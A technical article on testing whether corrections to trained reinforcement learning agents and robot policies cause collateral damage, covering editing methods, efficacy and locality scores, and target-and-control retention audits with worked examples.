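# Measuring collateral damage from corrections to reinforcement learning agents

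## What a correction can break and why average return may not show it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The trained agent usually has faults, and developers often want to remove one without training a new agent from scratch. A correction is any change they make to a trained agent for that purpose, and it turns the original agent into the corrected agent.

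Collateral damage is behaviour that was acceptable before a correction, lay outside the correction's intended scope and is worse afterwards. It is easy to miss because an agent's average score, the usual measure of its quality, can rise while the damage happens.

### The agent, its states and its return

For example, an agent might have to cross levels in a simple video game. Each level is a strip of ground with gaps and an exit, and a few levels also contain hazards, such as lava pools. At every step the agent receives a state, which describes its position, its speed and what lies ahead, and responds with an action, such as stepping or jumping. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of action a in state s. In modern agents, a neural network computes the policy.

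*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) gives the standard formal framework, the Markov decision process. It consists of the possible states and actions, a rule for which state follows from the current state and action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a time limit. One run from start to finish is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many researchers discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ below 1. In the game, reaching the exit earns 1 and everything else earns 0, without discounting, so the average return is the success rate.

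The visitation distribution describes how often each state occurs when a given policy runs. It depends on the agent as well as on the levels: an agent that jumps early seldom stands at the very edge of a gap. If d_π(s) is the expected number of times that state s occurs in an episode under policy π, the average return is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, r(s,a).$$

The policy appears twice, once openly and once inside d_π. A correction can do harm through either.

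### Ways of correcting a trained agent

Suppose the original agent fails in 5% of levels without hazards because it jumps too late at wide gaps. Its developers could calculate a change to the network's weights, the numbers inside it, and apply that change directly. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (Abbas and Seraj, 2026) did this to a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations rather than reward. When told to put a cube and then a banana in a bowl, the robot dropped the cube too soon. A clearer wording of the instruction mostly fixed the problem, so Abbas and Seraj computed the weight change that makes the network process the original wording as it processes the clearer one. Successes on 128 new simulator starts rose from 27 to 106.

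Fine-tuning on failures means training further on the cases that went wrong. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) describes one such pipeline for robot policies, which collects 50 runs per task, keeps the failures, and has an AI agent write repair programs. These programs produce corrective demonstrations from the states where the policy performed poorly. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) mixes corrective experience one to one with the original demonstrations to limit forgetting, which can be severe. In a comparison in *HOST* (2026), three imitation-trained robot policies kept between 20% and 43% of their earlier success on old tasks after fine-tuning on a new one. The comparison is used to promote a rival method, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

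Developers can also try to remove a skill by subtracting it from the policy's weights. They train a copy of the network on that skill alone, take the difference between its weights and the starting weights, and subtract a multiple of this difference from the full policy. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on an imitation-trained robot policy with ten skills. Subtraction suppressed some skills completely but also harmed skills that had no obvious connection to them.

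Activation steering changes a network's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. In an early example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), adding a particular vector to the activations often drew a maze-running agent towards the top-right corner. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) compute such a vector from scored trajectories. Removing the vector restores the original agent exactly, whereas undoing any other correction exactly requires a saved copy of the weights. But while the vector is in place, it is added in every state, so steering can change behaviour it was not meant to affect, just as editing the weights can.

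The remaining method changes the reward and trains the agent again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which a designer writes a reward function, trains an agent, watches what it does and edits the reward to remove the unwanted incentive. Its method replaces the hand editing with a term learned from preferences between pairs of trajectories and added to the designer's reward. A penalty keeps this term near zero on pairs that the old reward already ranked correctly.

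Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, patch a learned reward locally. They flag states that should earn less and subtract a penalty that is largest at each flagged state and fades with distance in the reward model's internal representation. Before accepting a patch, they check it against protected states from the demonstrations and reject or narrow any patch that lowers the reward there.

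Both safeguards protect the reward but not the policy. Training maximises the total reward over a whole episode, so a penalty in one place can change what the agent does elsewhere, even where the reward hasn't changed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that fixing the reward on a few transitions may be enough to turn a very bad policy into an optimal one, so a small error in a patch could also have large effects.

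### Two routes to damage

The first route runs through shared parameters. A neural network has no separate entry for each state; the same weights compute the action everywhere. If a correction changes the weights θ by a small amount Δθ, the network's output f in some other state s′ changes by roughly

$$\nabla_\theta f(s') \cdot \Delta\theta,$$

which is zero only when that state's gradient is at right angles to the change. Tang and Berseth use this approximation to explain policy churn, the shift in an agent's actions on states outside the batch of data that it is training on. In the game, the edge of a lava pool may look to the network much like the edge of a gap. Teach the agent to jump earlier at gaps and it jumps earlier at lava, and lands in it.

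Abbas and Seraj saw something similar when they made their repair in the robot's output layer. The smallest weight change that kept the gripper shut on the cube also pushed it shut almost as strongly while the arm approached the banana. The gripper now closed at the start of 94% of episodes, before the arm had reached anything, and none of 64 attempts succeeded, compared with 5 with the unedited weights. Shared weights work the same way in an agent that learned from reward.

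The second way a correction can cause failures is by leading the agent into states where it already behaved poorly. Suppose the correction changes the agent's action only at wide gaps. The agent now jumps earlier and lands in a different spot, which in a few levels is a ledge beside a lava pool. The correction didn't change how the agent acts on the ledge, but the original agent almost never stood there, so training barely shaped its behaviour there and nobody had noticed that the behaviour was poor. Comparing the two agents on states recorded from the original would show only the intended change.

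In fine-tuning, the routes reinforce each other. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides a task into states close to the start and states far from it, which the agent reaches only by getting through the close ones. An agent still learning the first level of a game generates data from that level. Each update adjusts shared weights to suit that data, and nothing preserves the agent's skill on later levels.

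One study used a simulated robot arm that had to complete four jobs in a row and had already learned the last two. Plain fine-tuning did about as badly as training from scratch. With an added term that penalised departures from the old policy on stored states from its earlier training, the agent completed all four jobs 80% of the time. The study aimed to speed up learning of the new task, but it is also direct evidence that a reinforcement learning agent can lose an old skill while it trains on other jobs, which is the kind of damage that matters here.

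Even a repair aimed at particular starting states can make an agent fail from others. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a care robot that learns to reach a patient from the kitchen but can no longer do so from the living room. The paper's method protects the starting states from which the controller already succeeds.

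### A rising average with a worse agent inside it

Suppose hazards occur in 1% of the game's episodes. The correction raises the success rate in the other 99% from 95% to 97%, but lowers it in the hazard episodes from 99% to 40%. Over 10,000 episodes, the expected failures are:

| Episodes | Number | Failures, original agent | Failures, corrected agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without hazards | 9,900 | 495 | 297 |
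| With hazards | 100 | 1 | 60 |
| All | 10,000 | 496 | 357 |

After the correction, the agent fails in 60% of hazard episodes, up from 1%. Overall success still rises from 95.0% to 96.4%, so a developer who looks only at average return, the usual measure, will ship the corrected agent.

The average is measured correctly, but it weights each kind of episode by how often it occurs, so the gain elsewhere adds 1.98 percentage points and the loss in hazards subtracts only 0.59. With these success rates, the average would fall only if hazards made up more than about 3.3% of episodes. A harsher reward would help somewhat. If every failure in a hazard episode incurred a penalty instead of earning zero, average return would fall once the penalty exceeded about 2.4 times the reward for reaching an exit. This works only if the designer thought of lava when writing the reward.

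Random testing may not even sample the problem. A test of 200 episodes contains two hazard levels on average, and about 13% of such tests contain none. Rarer failures require larger tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) notes that it takes at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. One agent in the paper, a simulated humanoid trained to stay upright, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A correction that made it fall ten times as often would lower its success rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

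Average return catches damage that is broad enough, so narrow damage is more dangerous. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) reports two ways of removing one user's corrections from a robot arm's policy. One lowered task success from 0.76 to 0.54, and the other lowered it to 0.02. Malomgré and Simoens trained a simulated four-legged agent that earns points for passing checkpoints, and changed its reward by adding a hard penalty for breaking certain movement limits. The violation rate dropped from 88.4% to 1.9%, but return also dropped, from 2.89 to 0.20, because the agent barely moved. Most of these runs stopped at about half the planned training.

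### Incomplete corrections and noise

A disappointing result after a correction may mean that the original fault remains, rather than that the correction caused collateral damage. Poupart and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal by either of two routes, then tried to steer it towards the upper one. Before steering, the agent took that route with probability 0.43. Three existing steering methods left the probability between 0.41 and 0.49, while their own raised it to 0.82. The existing methods build their steering vector from the difference between activations on good and bad trajectories, but that difference is zero at the fork, where the agent chooses its route. Such a correction fails without breaking anything, so the remedy is a more effective correction rather than a narrower one.

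Noise is harder to distinguish from damage. Abbas and Seraj reran their robot policy with the same weights and simulator seeds, and about a third of the paired outcomes flipped between success and failure. This rate will differ between simulators and agents, so each project has to measure its own. On one of their tasks, placing butter on a raisin box, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 episodes the first time and 8 of 16 when they ran it again. The edited policy succeeded in 10 of 16, but sixteen episodes are too few to tell whether the edit did damage. Noise is also a problem in the game, where the standard error of the difference in success with 200 episodes per agent is about 2 percentage points, which is larger than the 1.4-point improvement.

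When a correction involves training, its effect also depends on randomness in learning, such as which batch of experience an update uses. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) separate this from randomness in the environment, such as starting conditions. They applied single updates from different random batches to trained agents and measured the return after each. For a simulated two-legged walker trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, the standard deviation of the return across updates was 799 points. A variant that penalised extreme outcomes reduced this to 196 with comparable average performance. Two agents can therefore earn similar returns even though one is much closer to a collapse in performance. Running one fine-tuned agent for more episodes also cannot show what the fine-tuning procedure tends to do, so developers have to repeat the fine-tuning to find out.

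To check a correction, testers first write down what should change and what should stay the same. They then test the corrected behaviour along with all the others, comparing the original and corrected agents' actions in each state and their returns. How much this reveals depends on the states and episodes they choose. Next, they count the episodes that the correction fixed and broke, measure the worst outcomes, and try levels the agent has never seen. Where random testing isn't enough, they can use a directed search to look for broken situations, and for some systems a formal proof can cover whole regions of behaviour. Changes inside the network may also warn of damage. Finally, testers decide whether to accept the correction.

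## Defining what should change and what should stay the same

To tell whether a correction did damage, testers first have to establish exactly what its developers wanted it to do. The instruction "Jump earlier at wide gaps", for example, doesn't specify whether a gap of medium width counts, or whether the agent should also jump earlier at a gap with lava at the bottom. The answers determine which changes in behaviour are within the correction's scope, and only changes outside that scope can be collateral damage.

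Researchers who edit facts in language models already have standard scores for whether an edit changed what it should and left everything else the same. Each score has a counterpart for agents, although parts of the definitions have to change.

### Scoring an edit to a language model

*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definitions. An edit pairs an input with the answer the model should now give. The edit's scope contains that input and others that mean the same thing. The edited model f′ should answer as the original model f did on every input outside the scope.

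For example, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, inserted the false statement that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Efficacy, which Yao and colleagues call reliability, measures whether the model now completes that statement with "medicine". Generalisation measures whether it does so when the statement is worded differently. Locality, also called specificity, measures whether its answers about everything else stayed the same. If E is the set of edits, N the set of rewordings and O the set of out-of-scope inputs, the scores are

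$$\text{Efficacy} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim E}\big[f'(x)=y\big]$$

$$\text{Generalisation} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim N}\big[f'(x)=y\big]$$

$$\text{Locality} = \Pr_{x\sim O}\big[f'(x)=f(x)\big].$$

The formula for locality compares the edited model's answer with the original model's answer, not with the correct one. Before an edit about a different physicist, the model in Meng and colleagues' example wrongly called the physicist Robert Millikan an astronomer. Two editing methods made the model call him a medical scientist instead. With the method that Meng and colleagues propose, the model still called him an astronomer, which is wrong but counts as perfect locality.

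An edit can score almost perfectly on efficacy and generalisation and still badly damage the model. When Yao and colleagues fine-tuned part of the language model GPT-J on new facts, efficacy was 99.9% and generalisation 97.5%, but locality was 1.0%. *KLOD* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports the same pattern in two more recent fine-tuning methods. The arithmetic mean of the three GPT-J scores is 66%, which hides the problem. *HoReN* (2026) uses the geometric mean, which would be 21% for this edit, but that still doesn't show which score was low.

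Locality also depends on which out-of-scope inputs the testers choose. According to the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), there are far too many to check, so researchers fix a limited set in advance. Meng and colleagues found that a random set can miss the damage. On unrelated facts drawn from a large pool, models edited by seven methods scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% for the unedited model. They then tested facts about similar subjects, counting how often the model still preferred the true answer to the newly inserted one. Plain fine-tuning reduced that rate from 78.1% to 40.4%. The two tests score answers differently, so the choice of facts may not explain the whole difference, but damage seems to concentrate near the target.

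### Correct answers and unchanged answers

Both of those tests compare the edited model with the correct answers rather than with the unedited model. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this common shortcut hides damage.

One problem is that the original model may already have been wrong. Liu and colleagues asked the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard test set, before making any edits. Its answers were consistent with the official ones only about 33% of the time. Even those answers almost never matched the official wording exactly. For example, a model can answer "MIT" when the official answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

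A more lenient scoring method gives the model the official answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and checks whether it predicts the next one. But "Institute of Technology" is easy to predict after "Massachusetts", whatever the question was. The model still scored 37.6% by this method on questions it had answered wrongly. Another common test checks only whether the model prefers the correct answer to one particular wrong answer, so it can miss a shift to any other answer.

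Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits at once with MEMIT, a standard method. Its λ setting penalises changes to how the network processes other facts, and a larger λ protects those facts more strongly. The table shows results on questions unrelated to the edits. The middle column is the lenient score, and the last column is the share of questions on which the edited and unedited models have the same most likely next token.

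| Protection of other facts, λ | Score against correct answers | Agreement with unedited model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unedited model | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 (strongest) | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 42.2% | 56.0% |
| 15,000 (usual setting) | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 1,500 | 43.1% | 38.4% |
| 150 (weakest) | 42.9% | 29.4% |

With the weakest protection, the score against correct answers rose 4.4 points after the edits, but the model's first choice changed on about 70% of the questions. At the usual setting, it changed on more than half. With another method, RLEdit, the score against correct answers was 36.7%, about 2 points below the unedited model's, but agreement with the unedited model fell to 1.65%.

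Low agreement shows that a model changed, but not whether it got worse. The measure uses only the token right after the question, so switching from "Massachusetts" to "MIT" counts as a change. The unedited model was often wrong too, so some changes may be improvements. Liu and colleagues also judge their measure by how well it tracks λ, which favours any measure of closeness to the original model, and they accept that λ doesn't fully determine locality. Still, a tester who looked only at the middle column would conclude that the edits had done no harm, even though most of the answers had changed. Testers can use agreement to find possible damage, but they also need some standard of correctness to judge whether a change is harmful.

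### The same scores for an agent

An agent acts over many steps, so its efficacy has to be measured over situations. A situation here is a level together with a state from which the agent starts to act, such as running towards a wide gap. Let F be the situations in which the original agent π showed the fault, N a set of variants of them, and O a set of states outside the scope. For the corrected agent π′,

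$$\text{Efficacy} = \Pr_{z\sim F}\big[\pi' \text{ avoids the fault from } z\big]$$

$$\text{Generalisation} = \Pr_{z\sim N}\big[\pi' \text{ avoids the fault from } z\big]$$

$$\text{Locality} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim O}\Big[1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)\big|\Big].$$

The last formula measures how much probability the correction has moved from some actions to others. If each agent always picks a single action in a given state, locality is the share of states in which the two agents pick the same one.

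In the game, F contains the wide gaps where the original agent fell, and N contains wide gaps with other widths, approach speeds and backgrounds. O contains everything from narrow gaps to flat ground, and should include the edges of lava pools in particular. These edges resemble the target gaps, so a correction is more likely to accidentally change the agent's behavior there than on flat ground.

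Some situations will be in F because the original agent was unlucky there once, and it would avoid the fault on a second try. To measure efficacy, testers should therefore run the original agent again from the same situations and compare its fault rate with the corrected agent's. Otherwise, they will credit the correction with improvement that is due to luck.

Testers can also base the scores on returns. *Reinforcement Unlearning* (2023) deals with making an agent forget one training environment. The agent's return should fall in that environment and stay the same in the others. Defining the scope by whole environments avoids arguments about individual states. But as the lava example showed, the average return in an environment can stay the same despite serious damage in a small part of it.

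### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

An agent's actions change what it sees next, whereas an edited model's answers don't change a fixed list of test questions. In the earlier example of the ledge beside the lava, the corrected agent's policy on the ledge is the same as before, so locality on that state is perfect. But if the agent now dies there on a level it used to finish, the correction has caused collateral damage. A scope that lists only states and actions will miss this damage, so it also has to list the outcomes that must be preserved. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues let their edited robot policies act, they found differences between skills that they couldn't see from stored labels.

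*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) deals with the same problem in a policy written as ordinary program code. Craftax is a survival game with nine floors. Gallego starts the old and new programs in the same world with the same random seed, which removes much of the noise until they choose different actions. If an edit shouldn't take effect before a certain floor, Gallego checks that both programs act identically until they reach it. This is an exact test of locality, and it suits program code because a rule that never runs can't affect anything. Changing a neural network's weights shifts its action probabilities slightly in almost every state, so testers would have to decide how much of a shift to tolerate.

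Efficacy can also mislead if testers stop measuring once the agent is past the fault. In Gallego's example, one routine succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the agent so depleted that it then has only a 20% chance of finishing the game, so it finishes 18% of the time overall. A routine that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves a 50% chance of finishing does so 40% of the time overall. Among real edits to the Craftax program, effects on reaching the next floor were also negatively correlated with effects on reaching the final floor. In the platform game, testers should therefore check whether the agent clears the gap and then reaches the exit.

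There is also often more than one correct action. The agent might clear a narrow gap by jumping from any of several spots, so a correction that moves the jump by one step lowers locality without doing harm, just as a language model can answer "MIT" instead of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and still be right. High agreement can also hide damage, which is the more dangerous error. In an episode of 200 steps, 99.5% agreement still allows one different action, and at the edge of a lava pool that action can send the agent into the lava. Action agreement therefore can't show whether a correction did damage, so testers also have to compare outcomes for each behaviour they want to keep.

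The idea of an unrelated item is the hardest part to transfer from language models to agents. Facts are more or less separate, but gaps vary continuously in width and the agent can approach them at any speed. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, suggest a useful approach, although they too worked with language models. For everything they taught a model, they wrote similar-looking test prompts to which the lesson didn't apply. For rules of behaviour, they checked whether the model refrained from acting when the rule didn't call for action.

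In one experiment, a model was taught invented words. Training small add-ons in every layer gave 99.7% accuracy on the words themselves but only 39.7% on the lookalikes. Training only the early layers gave 97.2% on the words and 68.0% on the lookalikes, but the model then did 44 points worse at using the words in new contexts. Narrowing the change improved locality but worsened generalisation. In the game, good lookalikes would be a narrow gap where a late jump is right and a lava pool that looks like a gap.

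The reward patches of Malomgré and Simoens draw the boundary by distance, and a correction to the policy could do the same. At distance d from the flagged state, in the reward model's internal representation, a patch's strength is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The developers set how far the patch reaches by choosing σ. The patch has 61% of its full strength at distance σ and about 1% at 3σ. This makes the scope explicit and easy to adjust, but situations that differ in important ways in the game can be close together in the network's representation. If the edges of gaps and lava pools are close together there, no value of σ will apply the patch to gap edges without also affecting lava edges, so the developers would still have to list the lava edges as protected.

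Changes outside the scope can also be welcome. The weight edit by Abbas and Seraj, aimed at one robot task, raised successes on an unrelated task, picking up eyeglasses, from 22 to 44 out of 64, though nine attempts that used to succeed now failed. Strictly, this is poor locality, but few developers would want to undo the edit, even if they might still want to know about the nine new failures.

### Drawing the scope: two edits in CoinRun

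CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent dodges buzzsaws and moving enemies to collect a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. In a 2020 experiment, researchers trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, then edited the weights to make the agent blind to particular hazards. Because these edits were meant to impair a working agent, efficacy here means a rise in failures. The experiment is good evidence about how to measure the extent of an edit's effects, but weaker evidence that a repair could be as selective. Removing information that a network uses may be easier than supplying information it lacks, and the researchers left open whether such editing could improve an agent.

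They first looked for patterns of activation in one hidden layer that corresponded to objects in the game. For a pattern with direction v, they changed the next layer's weights so that the layer would in effect multiply its incoming activations by

$$P = I-\frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

before doing anything else. This removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and sorted the failures by what the agent had hit. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed for each cause.

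| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other causes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

After the buzzsaw edit, buzzsaw failures rose 34-fold and no other type of failure became more common, but the other types are so rare that the test could have missed moderate collateral damage. For example, the original agent hit right-moving enemies in only 12 of 10,000 levels. Even a doubling to 24 would have been a difference of only about two standard errors, barely distinguishable from chance.

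The enemy edit is harder to judge. Failures from left-moving enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, as intended, but failures from right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. That increase, from 12 levels to 97, is far more than chance would produce. Yet the researchers report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They also note that enemies can change direction. An enemy might have been moving left when the agent needed to see it and right when they collided. That failure would be an intended result of blinding the agent to left-moving enemies, even though the table counts it under right-moving ones.

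Whether the edit did collateral damage therefore depends on the scope of the intended change. If the scope is "collisions with enemies moving left", the edit caused an eightfold rise in a failure outside that scope, and about 16% of the added failures are collateral damage. If the scope is "collisions with enemies", the edit did no detectable damage. The researchers' own reading fits a scope somewhere in between, such as "enemies that were moving left when the agent had to react". That reading can't be tested with the published percentages. A test would have to record each enemy's direction over time and count collisions with enemies that never moved left. If those collisions had also risen, the edit would have reached further than intended. Testers should write down the scope before they see the table, because choosing it afterward would let them pick the verdict they prefer.

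The experiment also shows why efficacy needs a reference point. The edit achieved only about 39% of full blindness to buzzsaws, although the 34-fold rise in buzzsaw failures alone would suggest that the agent could no longer see them. The researchers measured full blindness by making the buzzsaws invisible and running the original agent, which then failed at buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels. The network evidently still had other ways of detecting buzzsaws after the edit. When the researchers repeated the edit, they couldn't get beyond about 50% blindness without affecting the agent's other abilities.

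Counting failures per level can be misleading. In the same run, with the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent's failures from all other causes fell from 0.36% of levels to 0.15%. Its weights hadn't changed, so it hadn't become better at dodging enemies. Most likely, it died at a buzzsaw before it could meet the enemies. A correction that makes an agent worse at one hazard can therefore make it appear better at later ones. This effect was probably small in the buzzsaw-blinded agent, since only about an eighth of levels ended at a buzzsaw. Where a correction has a larger effect, testers can avoid the problem by counting failures per encounter with each hazard, or by starting the agent just in front of it.

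## Testing the corrected behaviour alongside all the others

To score efficacy and locality for an agent, testers need a list of behaviours and a way to measure each one. In a target-and-control test, they measure both the behaviour that the correction should change (the target) and behaviours that should stay the same (the controls). Every measurement is a closed-loop test, meaning that the agent's actions determine what it sees next.

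The most detailed example is the audit in which Wang and colleagues subtracted skills from a robot policy trained on demonstrations. The procedure also applies to reinforcement learning agents, though the exact numbers may not.

### The procedure

Testers first list the skills and decide what counts as success in each. In the platform game, the target skill is clearing wide gaps, and the control skills include clearing narrow gaps, jumping over lava pools and reaching the exit. Testers can ask the robot for a skill in writing, but the game agent takes no instructions, so they have to start it just in front of the right obstacle.

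They then run the original agent on every skill from a fixed set of starting states. A skill at which the original agent rarely succeeds is a poor control, because its success rate can hardly fall.

After the correction, testers run the corrected agent on the whole list again. If the success rate on control j was s_j before the correction and is s′_j afterwards, the agent has retained a share r_j = s′_j / s_j. With K controls, the summary figures are

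$$\text{mean retention}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} r_j, \qquad \text{worst retention}=\min_j r_j.$$

If a skill's score is a return that can be negative or close to zero, the ratio makes no sense, and testers should report the difference instead.

Mean retention and worst retention are both necessary. Suppose a correction leaves eight of nine controls unchanged but lowers success at lava pools from 99% to 40%. Mean retention is still 93%, while worst retention is 40%. Adding more easy controls would raise the mean further without making the agent any safer. But worst retention is the lowest of several noisy measurements, so one control will often look bad by chance. Testers can rerun that control from new starting states before they attribute the drop to the correction.

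Wang and colleagues recommend setting the pass marks in advance and reporting the two retention figures along with the raw counts for the target and every control. They also recommend that developers say which starting states they used for tuning and what data and training the correction needed.

### Removing one skill at a time

The policy in the audit has about 1.4 billion parameters and controls a simulated robot arm. Its ten skills come from a benchmark called LIBERO-Goal and include opening a drawer, turning on a stove and putting a wine bottle on a rack. To remove skill i, Wang and colleagues computed

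$$\theta_{\text{edited}}=\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

Here θ is the full policy's weights, θ_i is the weights of the copy trained on that skill alone, and θ_base is the copy's weights before that training. α sets the strength of the edit. With α at 1, they ran each of the ten skills 20 times after each of the ten edits, for 2,000 episodes in total. Before any edit, the policy succeeded in at least 95% of trials on every skill.

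A skill counted as removed if its success rate fell to 20% or less, and the controls counted as partly kept if their average success rate stayed at 40% or more.

| Outcome | Number of edits | Success on the target | Mean retention of the controls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Target removed, controls partly kept | 5 | 0–15% | 44–65% |
| Target not removed | 3 | 30–100% | 10–44% |
| Target and all controls collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |

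The pass mark for the controls is lenient. Even the five best edits kept only 58% of control performance on average, which would be unacceptable in most repairs.

Wang and colleagues advise leaving edits that fail to remove their target out of any average of locality, because an edit that does nothing would look perfectly precise. One edit on a different set of tasks came close to doing nothing, since the target and all three controls still succeeded every time. But the three failed edits in the table did cause harm. The edit meant to stop the robot putting a bowl on top of a cabinet left that skill at 30% and kept only 10% of control performance. Developers may be tempted to leave a failed correction in place and add another, so they need to test the controls even when a correction fails.

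### Choosing the strength of an edit

For each of the five skills they could remove, Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest edit strength at which that skill failed in all 20 trials. They then tested the edit on 20 new starting states. The last column gives the lowest success rate among the controls.

| Skill removed | Strength, α | Target successes | Mean retention | Worst control |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
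| Open the middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 78% | 35% |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 48% | 0% |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 0% |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 4% | 0% |

Mean retention across the five edits was 52%, and four of them completely destroyed at least one control. A developer who tested only the targets would consider all five edits perfect.

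The cream cheese edit shows how tuning can cause the damage. At strength 1.0, the robot still succeeded at the target in 15% of trials, and the edit retained 64% of control performance. Raising the strength to 1.25 eliminated those successes but cut retention to 4%. The starting states also changed between the two measurements. However, retention changed by less than 4 percentage points for the three edits that stayed at strength 1.0, so the extra strength is the likely cause of the drop.

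Wang and colleagues had chosen this strength by looking only at the target. For the middle drawer edit, they also measured three controls while tuning. Lowering the strength from 1.0 to 0.75 raised average success on those controls from 38% to 75%, while success on the target stayed at zero. On the new starting states, average success across all nine controls was 74%. Measuring even a few controls during tuning can therefore prevent a lot of damage, but the final test still needs separate starting states and the full list of controls.

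A strength that works for one edit may not work when developers repeat the training that produced it. Wang and colleagues trained the copy for the middle drawer skill three times, changing only the random order of the data. At strength 1.0, success rates on the target after the three edits were 0%, 70% and 5%.

### Separating the edit's effect from its size

Any large enough change to a network's weights will break something. To see whether the direction of the change mattered, Wang and colleagues also made a random edit of the same size. The table compares success rates after that edit and after the middle drawer edit, both at full strength.

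| Policy | Middle drawer (target) | Bowl on stove | Wine bottle on cabinet | Top drawer and bowl |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unedited | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Random edit | 75% | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Middle drawer edit | 0% | 100% | 15% | 0% |

The random edit did much less harm to the target, so removing the skill depended on the direction of the edit. Most of the damage to the wine bottle skill also depended on direction. But even the random edit cut the top drawer skill's success by more than half, so that skill may be fragile. Developers can use the same comparison on any weight edit. If a random edit damages a control skill about as much as the real edit does, a smaller edit might avoid the damage. If the random edit does little harm, the real edit probably changes something that the control skill also uses, and developers may need to change different weights.

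Wang and colleagues did less collateral damage when they changed fewer weights. They subtracted the edit only from the weights that process images and language, and left those that produce movements unchanged. Success on the target still fell to 0%, but average success on the three controls was 70% rather than 38%.

Success on the controls also seems to depend on how much the skills overlap. On three other sets of tasks, none of the twelve edits removed its target while preserving the controls. In one of these sets, where every task is to pick up an object and put it in a basket, average success on the controls fell to 5.8%. Wang and colleagues treat overlap as a hypothesis because they didn't measure it directly. The result doesn't seem specific to one network design, because two other robot policies still averaged 51% and 55% success on the controls in LIBERO-Goal.

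Other removal methods cause different damage. Wang and colleagues removed the middle drawer skill in five ways and tested the same nine controls from the same starting states. Gradient ascent trains the policy to get worse at reproducing demonstrations of the target skill. NegGrad+ and Gradient-Difference also do this while training on demonstrations of the other skills. With all five methods, the policy succeeded at the target skill in 0 of 20 attempts.

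| Method | Average success on controls | Worst control |
|---|---:|---:|
| No edit | 93.3% | 85% |
| Subtraction | 73.9% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 66.1% | 0% |
| Gradient-Difference | 88.3% | 35% |
| Retraining without the skill | 95.6% | 85% |

Gradient-Difference beats subtraction by 14 points on average, but both do worst at opening the top drawer and putting the bowl inside, with 7 successes out of 20. The retrained policy succeeded 18 times out of 20 on that task, so a policy can lose the middle drawer skill without losing this one. The comparison covers one target and one training run per method, which isn't enough to rank the methods in general.

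### Combining corrections and training afterwards

Corrections that are fairly safe separately can do severe damage together. The middle drawer edit and the wine bottle edit each left the robot able to put the bowl on the stove in every trial. When Wang and colleagues applied one after the other at full strength, success fell to 0% on all four skills they tested, including the bowl task. Weakening the edits so that the combined edit was about as large as a single one didn't help much. Average success on the controls was 10% with two skills removed and zero with three or more. Developers who correct an agent repeatedly therefore need to rerun the entire list of tests after each correction, because testing each correction separately won't reveal this damage.

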